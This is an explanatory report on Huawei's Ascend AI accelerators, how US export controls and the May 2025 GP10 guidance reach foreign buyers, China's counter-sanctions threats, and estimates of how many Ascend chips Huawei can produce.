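# Huawei Ascend exports and the prospect of rival compute supply blocs

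## Ascend chips, US export controls and compute governance by denial

Ascend is a family of AI chips designed by Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. Huawei sells them mainly in China, but since 2025 it has also offered the chips, or computing time on them, to buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Egypt. The United States has responded with legal warnings and rival offers of American hardware. This matters for AI governance because the United States has for several years tried to influence who can build powerful AI by controlling who can buy the chips needed for it. A supplier outside the control of the United States and its allies could weaken that method.

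### What a buyer of AI computing buys

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can therefore do many of them at once, while a general-purpose processor can do only a few. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia.

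Developers train large models on thousands of chips that continually exchange results, because a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not fit in one chip's memory and a single chip would take centuries to train a leading model. The computing power behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), which argues for keeping US controls. Running a finished model for many users, known as inference, also takes many chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia to operate its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

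Buyers of AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside each accelerator and feed it data. Without enough HBM, the accelerator's arithmetic units stand idle. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing an investigation by the news site The Information, that Huawei has since told some clients to find their own memory. A foreign government that wants a working data centre would find it hard to use accelerators sold without memory.

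Networking matters almost as much, and Huawei uses it to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 accelerators and its Atlas 950 SuperPod links 8,192, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72, though each is more powerful. Software is another obstacle, because most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A buyer of Ascend chips has to move that code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, or hire people who can. Once the code has been moved, the work needed to move it back discourages a return to Nvidia. Large clusters also break down often, so the buyer needs spare parts, updates and technicians for years, which gives the supplier some continuing leverage.

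A customer can avoid much of this by renting computing power. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

### The Ascend line and its Chinese rivals

Huawei was offering the Ascend 910B and its successor, the 910C, when its foreign sales effort drew American attention in 2025. The 950 family followed in 2026. DeepSeek chose the 950DT, a version with faster and larger memory for inference. The 950 chips are the first Ascend accelerators to use Huawei-designed memory, though the company has disclosed little about how it makes that memory. Huawei plans to sell the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028.

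Huawei designs its Ascend chips but depends on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It mainly uses Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer. US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC, a more advanced Taiwanese foundry, and according to McGuire, US and allied controls on chipmaking machines have held SMIC to the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, a chip from 2020. Despite the ban, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) in 2023 and 2024. McGuire thinks it possible that most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips came from TSMC.

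Ascend chips trail Nvidia's best, but the gap matters less for inference (running models) than for training. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware but rely more on domestic chips to run them. A foreign ministry that wants a chatbot for its civil servants is mostly buying inference, so Ascend is a more plausible substitute for it than for a laboratory training a frontier model.

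Several Chinese firms besides Huawei design AI chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, describes Huawei and Cambricon as set to dominate the country's AI server market. Behind them are Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Li (2026), in *China GPU race, Part 2*, treats the first four as challengers to Nvidia, and Cao (2026), in *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*, pairs Hygon with Moore Threads. No foreign sale of accelerators by any of these firms has drawn wide notice. This is weak evidence that there have been none, since small deals could easily go unreported.

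There is some reason to doubt that China's other AI chipmakers will export much soon, because several of them own no factories. After the United States tightened its rules for foundries in November 2026, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame all stressed their ties to domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). An industry analyst told the outlet that such firms may have to reassess when, and at what scale, they can secure manufacturing capacity. For now, a country other than the United States and China that wants Chinese accelerators is in practice dealing with Huawei.

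### How US law reaches a chip made abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the export, re-export and use of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

1. It establishes whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others*, a law firm's guide, lists four ways in: the item is in the United States; it is of US origin, wherever it now sits; it was made abroad but contains more than a minimal share of controlled American content; or it is the foreign-made "direct product" of certain American technology.
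2. It checks whether this particular transaction needs a licence, which is BIS's permission to go ahead. The answer depends on the kind of item, the destination, the user and the use. Many transactions in items subject to the EAR need none.
3. If a licence is necessary, the company applies. BIS weighs some applications case by case and meets others with a "presumption of denial", which means that the applicant should expect a refusal.

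The Entity List changes the second and third steps for named organisations. BIS lists those it believes act, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. With effect from 16 May 2019, it added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including the chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon. The affiliates were in 26 destinations, among them Egypt, Oman, Qatar and Singapore. From that date, anyone supplying Huawei with any item subject to the EAR needed a licence, under a presumption of denial. BIS's order, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a 13-count federal indictment accusing Huawei of, among other things, causing exports of goods and financial services from the United States to Iran without a licence. A committee of several departments adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a listing tends to last.

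The Entity List's restrictions apply only to the organisations it names, so a listed company's overseas subsidiary or joint venture can fall outside them if it has another name. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

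The 2019 listing also left a gap in manufacturing, because a foundry in Taiwan could use American machines to make Huawei a chip that contained nothing American. In 2020 BIS closed the gap with a special version of the foreign direct product rule, the part of the EAR that extends US control to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. This version applies to listed companies marked "footnote 1", including Huawei, and has two conditions, set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

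A chip meets the product condition if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory contains some American machinery, so few modern chips fall outside this condition. The customer condition is met if the supplier knows that a footnote 1 company is a party to the deal, for instance as purchaser or end user, or that the chip will go into something that company makes, buys or orders. When both conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR and its supplier needs a licence, even if the chip never enters the United States.

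"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS expects suppliers to make enquiries. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of answers to companies' questions, considers a parts maker that knows some of its goods will end up with a listed company but not which ones. The parts maker should ask its customer, and if the customer does not answer, everything in the shipment needs a licence. Others in the supply chain can also be liable after a violation, because General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing that it is tied to one.

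A separate version of the rule covers powerful accelerators regardless of who designs them, and it now applies to all destinations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 while formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. Without a rule of this kind, Washington would find it much harder to control shipments of Nvidia's chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to third countries.

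Export controls give the United States a legal claim over a very large share of the world's chips. The claim is effective when a company has something to lose, such as access to American machines, software or customers. Nvidia and TSMC comply because they could not do business otherwise. Huawei has been cut off for years and has far less to lose, so pressure on its exports has to fall mostly on the buyers.

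### Refusing chips and attaching conditions

Denial-based compute governance means influencing who can build powerful AI by withholding chips or supplying them only on conditions. The approach is appealing because accelerators are physical goods that only a few firms can make, whereas algorithms and trained models can be copied. McGuire argues that chips are the only ingredient of AI in which the United States has a large advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in all the others, including data, research talent and electricity generation.

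Refusing outright to sell chips is the simpler form of control. In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of accelerators at least as capable as the A100, to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI at scale. The Entity List works the same way for individual companies. After refusing, the supplier only has to monitor for smuggling, but it gains no say over what the buyer does next.

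Conditional supply means providing chips only if the buyer gives something in return, and the United States has even applied it to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best accelerator, to Chinese customers in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The rule that followed in January 2026 requires exporters to certify that their customers have sufficient security procedures and that an outside laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

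For third countries, the conditions tend to concern who may use the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt there if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud firm can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can.

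A government accepts conditions such as inspections, or turning away Chinese customers, only because it expects to get no chips otherwise. Both forms of denial therefore assume that the buyer has no comparable supplier elsewhere. A supplier is comparable if it can provide chips that suit the buyer's own purpose, in the quantity it needs, with the memory, software and support to make them useful, and without a legal risk that cancels the benefit. The assumption can hold for a company that wants to train a frontier model but fail for a ministry with modest needs.

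Supplying chips with conditions is probably more fragile than refusing to supply them. Refusal fails only when a rival actually delivers, but a supplier may soften its conditions as soon as a buyer can credibly say it has another offer, whether or not the rival could fill the order.

People close to the industry disagree about how well the premise holds. McGuire does not consider Huawei a rising competitor and takes its difficulties as proof that the controls work. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called them a "failure" in May 2025 and argued that they push China to develop its own chips (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*). Both may be partly right, because the controls can hold Huawei back now while giving it more reason to catch up.

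### What would count as a supply bloc

If the premise failed widely enough, the market could split into supply blocs, groups of countries that get their AI chips, software and cloud services mainly from one supplier state and accept its conditions. China has at least the ambition to build one. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export the Chinese technology stack, meaning chips, software and models together.

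The definition is deliberately strict. "Mainly" excludes a country that runs one Ascend cluster beside a much larger stock of Nvidia chips, since that country is hedging or bargaining. Chips must be installed and working, so ministerial speeches, memoranda of understanding and pending bids do not count. The buyer must also depend on the supplier for software and services, since hardware alone is easier to replace, and must accept terms such as a bar on the rival's equipment or a limit on who may use the data centre. A country that buys Chinese chips without such terms has a second supplier but has not joined a bloc, though the effect on American efforts to attach conditions could be much the same.

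At the end of 2025, a Chinese compute bloc barely existed. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

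## The May 2025 US warning against using Ascend chips anywhere

On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a three-page notice about Chinese accelerators, aimed at Huawei's customers. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies in the United States and abroad that using an Ascend chip without BIS's permission risks breaking American law. It applied an existing rule, GP10, to a class of chips that BIS believes Huawei and other Chinese firms obtained illegally.

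### From American technology to a foreign buyer

BIS's argument has four steps, and a buyer breaks the law only if every one of them holds.

1. The chip is subject to the EAR. BIS reasons that a Chinese firm probably designed it with American software, or that a foundry made it with machines that are themselves the direct product of American technology, or both. The foreign direct product rules then apply, whether the foundry is in China or elsewhere.
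2. Someone in the supply chain needed a licence. BIS points to the moment when the designer sends its design files to the foundry, and to the moment when the foundry hands over the finished chip. It adds any deal involving a company marked footnote 1 on the Entity List, as Huawei is, or footnote 4, a similar mark for companies linked to supercomputing.
3. Nobody had that licence, so one or more violations probably took place.
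4. GP10 forbids anyone who knows of the violation to sell, buy, order, finance, store, transport, use or "otherwise service" the chip.

Lichtenbaum (2025) notes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that a companion provision also bars negotiations toward such dealings. Lichtenbaum is a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department. On this reading, a ministry could be legally exposed while still discussing a bid.

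The alleged violation happens before the buyer acquires the chip. A company that uses a chip in its own country would ordinarily need no US licence, because BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter of the EAR that contains GP10, requires one only where the regulations say so. GP10 changes this by restricting later use of a chip involved in an earlier violation, much as the law on stolen goods restricts dealing in stolen property.

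The third step is the firmest, because BIS issues the licences and would know if it had granted one. The first step rests on inference about particular factories. The inference is sound for the dies that TSMC made, since TSMC's plants rely on American equipment, and probably for SMIC's too. It would weaken if a Chinese foundry could run an advanced production line without American machines and Huawei could design its chips without American software. That would be hard, since the rule counts even testing equipment.

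BIS's confidence varies within the three-page document. It writes in the summary that these chips were "likely" developed or produced in violation of the controls, but a page later it writes that they "may have been".

### Which chips the warning covers

BIS names the Ascend 910B, the 910C and the 910D, the last of which Huawei was still developing at the time, but calls the list illustrative. The warning covers any chip that meets the parameters of control number 3A090, the entry for powerful accelerators in the US list of controlled goods, if its developer or producer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Freshfields reads it the same way. The warning therefore covers an accelerator from Cambricon or Moore Threads if it is fast enough.

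"Fast enough" depends mainly on total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the greatest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. Each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition, so the formula counts it twice. Manufacturers normally count both in their advertised speeds, so a reader can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, to get the formula's result. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes speeds quoted in different formats comparable. If the results still differ between formats, the highest one counts.

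BIS (2023) set the thresholds in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its size. Slower chips can fall under 3A090 if they have a high enough "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
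| Ascend 910B | about 320 | 16 | about 5,120 | 1.1 times |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | 16 | about 12,500 | 2.6 times |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.7 times |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |

The 910B's speed is the figure usually quoted. The 910C's is the roughly 300,000 trillion operations per second that Huawei advertises for its CloudMatrix 384 system, divided by the system's 384 chips. Huawei announced the 950's speed in September 2025, along with a 4-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

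The 910B only narrowly exceeds the main threshold. A slower version running at 280 trillion operations per second would score 4,480, which is below the threshold, but the density tests would still cover it. The 950 scores lower than the older 910C but is still well above the threshold. BIS doesn't need to name the 950 for the warning to apply, but a buyer has to calculate the chip's score to find out that it does.

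### The change of wording

BIS announced the guidance in a press release that was blunter than the guidance itself. According to The Japan Times, BIS originally wrote that the guidance made clear that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" breaches US export controls. BIS removed the phrase within days. The current version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese advanced chips. It is still dated 13 May and does not mention the change.

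Neither version is law, but they describe the law differently. To establish a breach of GP10, BIS must show that a particular chip was subject to the EAR, that a violation involving it had occurred, and that the user knew. In the original release, BIS treated all of this as settled for every Ascend chip and every user in the world. The word "risk" leaves each element open to dispute. It also allows a cautious bank or telecoms operator to weigh the warning against the price of the chips, rather than rule them out as it would under a flat ban.

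Still, the revision changed less than it seemed to. BIS continued to address the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", keeping its claim to worldwide reach. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a prohibition for American and non-American persons alike. BIS has long read the underlying ban this way. In *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision about goods sent to Libya, it applies the same list of forbidden dealings to any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

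### What counts as knowledge

The most important phrase in the guidance may be "high probability", which BIS uses twice about the missing licences and which is the EAR's threshold for knowledge. Lichtenbaum concludes that by telling the industry of this probability, BIS has in effect ensured that GP10's knowledge requirement is met.

BIS first used GP10 in this way against Russia. Until 2022, according to Lichtenbaum, the prohibition mostly came up when a company reported its own illegal export and had to leave the goods alone until BIS granted a waiver. In March 2022 BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of its rules, and the list grew to hundreds. BIS warned that anyone anywhere who serviced one of them, even inside Russia, "risks violating the EAR". In the agency's view, this effectively grounded the aircraft for international flights.

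The comparison with Russian aircraft supports BIS's legal theory, but the facts were stronger in the Russian case. BIS could identify each aircraft and point to a flight that had broken the rules. With Ascend, it names whole models, and the alleged offence took place between a designer and a foundry, where the buyer could not see it. Airliners also have to land at foreign airports and keep buying parts from Western manufacturers, while a rack of accelerators stays in one building and Huawei can service it.

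A foreign buyer can contest the presumption in several ways, none of them easy. BIS suggests asking the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of production technology to the foundry and the transfer of the finished chip back. Huawei is unlikely to be able to confirm either, because licences involving it face a presumption of denial. The buyer could try to show that the chip is below the 3A090 thresholds, which the figures above rule out for the main Ascend models, or that its makers used no relevant American technology. The second would require details of SMIC's machinery that SMIC and Huawei have little reason to disclose. The buyer could also ask BIS for permission. Crowell notes that the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips do not help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

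A company cannot defend itself by saying it did not ask. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination or use, and the EAR treats wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. A well-funded defendant might still argue that a general notice cannot prove what the defendant knew about a particular chip, since the presumption appears in BIS's guidance and not in the regulations. It is unclear who would win, and few companies with American business would want to be the test case.

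The one exception is that BIS will not take action against a party that obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. This covers a laboratory that cuts open a 910C to study it, but probably not a ministry that installs a trial cluster for civil servants to use, because those chips also do ordinary work.

### The companies around the chip

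According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have gone further than the guidance in meetings with industry groups, saying they would regard most activities connected to a covered chip as raising a GP10 issue. For example, a company could face enforcement for exporting any component for a third party to build into an Ascend server, or for providing updates for software on an Ascend machine if the software supports the use of the chip.

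Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. GP10 concerns dealings in the item that was the subject of the violation, and a firm that sells a power supply or a network switch is arguably not using or servicing the accelerator beside it. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and explain its reasoning. In the meantime, he advises American firms to check whether their customers have such chips in their operations.

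That advice could affect a foreign buyer more than the warning addressed to buyers. A data centre depends on many suppliers besides the maker of its accelerators. If American suppliers stay away because their lawyers cannot tell what GP10 covers, the project becomes slower and more expensive even if BIS never acts.

### Is renting computing time "use"?

A customer who rents Ascend computing through a cloud service never owns or touches a chip. Whether GP10 applies to this customer is unsettled.

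The customer's best argument comes from past BIS opinions. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. If the service is not subject to the EAR, its buyer has arguably not dealt in a controlled item.

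However, the opinions concerned what the provider supplies. GP10 forbids "use" as well as export, and in everyday speech a company that trains a model on rented chips is using them. In the summary of its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS likewise describes Chinese companies that rent capacity in foreign data centres as "using" American semiconductors. The summary is explanatory text and does not define "use" for GP10, but a BIS lawyer would certainly cite it.

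Renting Ascend chips looks less risky than owning them, though still not safe. A renter can stop at short notice and has no hardware for the United States to trace. The warning also applies less clearly to a renter than to the data centre's operator, which plainly stores, uses and services the chips.

### What a foreign company stands to lose

BIS warns of imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions". For wilful violations, the statute behind the EAR allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. People convicted of violations also forfeit property they used in the offence or gained from it, and the Commerce Secretary may refuse them export licences.

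Prison and fines mean little to a foreign company with no staff or assets that the United States can reach. Losing access to American goods is a more serious threat, because the United States can impose it without the company's cooperation. If BIS denies the company export privileges or puts it on the Entity List, its suppliers have to comply or risk penalties themselves. A telecoms operator that runs one Ascend cluster may depend on American chips, software and network equipment for everything else, so the cluster would have to be very cheap to justify the risk of losing them.

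Banks are a further obstacle because GP10 forbids financing as well as use, and most international banks need access to the American financial system. A lender may turn down an Ascend project even if the borrower is willing to take the risk.

Exposure therefore varies widely between buyers. A state company in the Gulf that is waiting for Nvidia chips has a lot to lose, but the guidance hardly threatens a firm that the United States has already sanctioned. It may even give such a firm a reason to buy from Huawei, the supplier that remains.

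Governments that buy Ascend chips for themselves count as persons under the EAR, but BIS is unlikely to fine a friendly ministry. It could instead threaten measures like those in its November 2026 rule, which lists import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of that rule. Such threats would strain diplomatic relations.

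### China's counter-threat

The guidance came just after trade talks in Geneva. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States agreed there to cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30%, and China agreed to cut its own to 10%. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached at the talks. On 19 May, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the ministry acknowledged the new wording of the press release but said that the "discriminatory nature and market-distorting essence" of the guidance was unchanged.

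Two days later the ministry moved from complaints to threats. A spokesperson said that any organisation or individual that implements or helps enforce the US measure may violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and will bear the legal consequences, according to a statement quoted in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang and Zhao, 2025).

Article 12 of that law forbids anyone to implement, or help implement, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* describes two resulting risks. Implementing rules from March 2025 let Chinese authorities summon a company for an interview and order it to correct its conduct. The injured Chinese party can also sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop.

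Third-country firms can face legal risk whether they follow the American or the Chinese rules. Suppose a Southeast Asian data-centre company with a subsidiary in Shanghai has ordered 910C servers. If it takes delivery, it risks breaching GP10. If it cancels and cites the American guidance, Huawei could sue it in China. Even the due diligence that BIS recommends may be risky, because the Chinese law does not define "assisting". Geopolitechs asks whether the term would cover due diligence prompted by the guidance, or a contract clause requiring compliance with it.

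The company's easiest way out is to cite a commercial reason for cancelling, such as price or delay, without mentioning BIS. Geopolitechs doubts that anyone could reliably tell a genuine change of plan from fear of American penalties. This makes the effect of the guidance hard to measure, since the firms it deters have good reason to hide why they cancelled.

In 2025 the Chinese threat had little enforcement behind it. Geopolitechs found only one publicly known case under Article 12. A European firm had refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan for an offshore oil-storage module after the United States sanctioned its Chinese builder. The builder sued in China, and the European firm eventually obtained a licence from the US Treasury and paid. The licence avoided a direct clash, and a buyer of Ascend chips would need similar permission from BIS.

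China has since become more willing to use such laws. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes the first use of two of them, both in May 2026. The Commerce Ministry used blocking rules that it had left unused for five years to forbid people and companies in China, including the subsidiaries of foreign firms, from complying with US sanctions on five refineries. Later that month the Justice Ministry used State Council Order 835, a regulation only a month old, against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. The Justice Ministry's measure is addressed to every organisation and individual, and Debevoise thinks the regulation arguably applies outside China.

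Neither measure concerns Ascend, and Debevoise is unsure what Order 835 would require of foreign parties abroad. But China could now issue a similar order about the Ascend guidance fairly quickly, and the US government appears to take the general danger seriously. On 30 November 2026 it warned American companies operating in China that recent moves by Beijing had made complying with US law riskier, according to *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (Scripps News, 2026). *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory covers six decrees and that in it the government rejects any claim that they are "routine measures".

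A company punished by one government might argue that the other compelled it to act. American courts have sometimes accepted this defence, known as foreign sovereign compulsion. In a price-fixing case about vitamin C, an appeals court sided with Chinese producers who said their government had required their conduct. Geopolitechs expects the defence to fail over Ascend, because American judges have grown more sceptical of it and tend to defer to the US government on national security. The defence would be even weaker for a third-country firm, whose own government has not ordered it to buy from Huawei.

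### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have brought any public case under the guidance, or to have withdrawn or amended it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records the guidance's adoption on 13 May 2025 and no later change. BIS promised to update the list of chips as needed, but the published list stops at the 910D and does not include the 950.

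The lack of cases is only weak evidence that BIS will not act. Its investigations are usually confidential, it generally has five years to bring charges, and there have been few large Ascend installations outside China to investigate. There are many inside China, and the guidance, read literally, applies to DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips as much as to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Yet BIS has made no visible attempt to punish Chinese users. It seems to want the warning mainly to deter buyers outside China, and it may prefer not to test the weaker parts of its argument in court.

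The November 2026 rule may have strengthened that argument, although its summary does not mention Ascend. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule, which the guidance relies on to bring Chinese accelerators under the EAR. It also added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored older ones for several groups of countries that include the Gulf states and Egypt. If an Ascend 910C is subject to the EAR, as BIS maintains, shipping one from China to any of these countries should now need its own licence. A buyer there could no longer plead ignorance of what happened at the foundry, because delivering the chip without a licence would itself be a violation. The buyer would have to argue that the chip is not subject to the EAR.

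## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make, and how many it can export

The American warning matters only to buyers who can get Ascend chips, and in 2026 there are too few even to meet Chinese demand. Huawei will probably finish between 0.8 and 1.5 million this year, with a combined computing power less than 4% of what Nvidia ships. Production is limited mainly by the supply of memory, and Huawei serves Chinese customers first.

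### From die to finished chip

A foundry prints dozens of dies on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires that connect them.

The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, because a foundry cannot print a single die larger than about 850 square millimetres. Huawei can therefore make at most half as many 910Cs as it has dies, so 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 chips.

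Large dies also fail more often. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of working dies, or yield, falls exponentially as the area grows:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI, a research group that published a detailed model of Huawei's output in 2026, illustrates the effect of die size with a Huawei smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same production line would. The formula gives about 18% for a 910C die and 35% for the Ascend 950's die of about 400 square millimetres. These yields are only illustrative, because the 70% is an assumption, but they help explain why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies and made it slower than the 910C once it had to rely on SMIC.

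Until recently Huawei could draw on roughly 2.9 million dies it had obtained from TSMC, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. In autumn 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out by about mid-2026, according to The Decoder.

SMIC probably has the capacity to replace TSMC's dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. But Huawei has to share this capacity. Tom's Hardware notes that smartphone chips compete for the same production lines, as do accelerators from Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 of them in 2026.

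SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the chip, against about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. A wafer started in December 2026 would yield finished chips around August 2027, so Huawei cannot respond quickly to a surge in orders.

Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms built up a stock of about 13 million HBM stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, before American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates how many more chips Huawei's part of that stock could support:

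1. Huawei received 80% of the stock, or about 166 million gigabytes.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. They used up about 122 million gigabytes, on the assumption that one package in five fails and takes its memory with it.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes or so could support about 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

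Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory left part of the stock unused in 2025. It infers the smuggling from two distributors' revenues and calls that estimate highly speculative.

Either way, Epoch AI expects the HBM stock to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on whatever HBM it can smuggle and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix despite the American restrictions, according to the investigation Stan describes.

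Huawei has partly avoided the problem with the 950PR, the cheaper of the two 950 models, which probably needs no HBM. It appears to use something close to LPDDR, a slower kind of memory common in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's specifications and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

Published estimates for 2025 differ fourfold. The best-known early figure for 2026 came from Bloomberg, which reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number (recounted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line.

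| Estimate | Made in | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | none given |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | none given |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 | none given |
| Bloomberg, cited by IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | about 600,000 (910C only) |
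| McGuire's median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's figures cover only the 910C, while Epoch AI's also include the 910B. Some estimates seem to cover what China could make from its own supplies, while others cover every chip Huawei finished, including those built from foreign dies and memory. That may be why McGuire and The Decoder attribute such different numbers to the same research firm. Bloomberg's figures also describe planned rather than actual output. They included dies already in Huawei's inventory and its own yield forecasts, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

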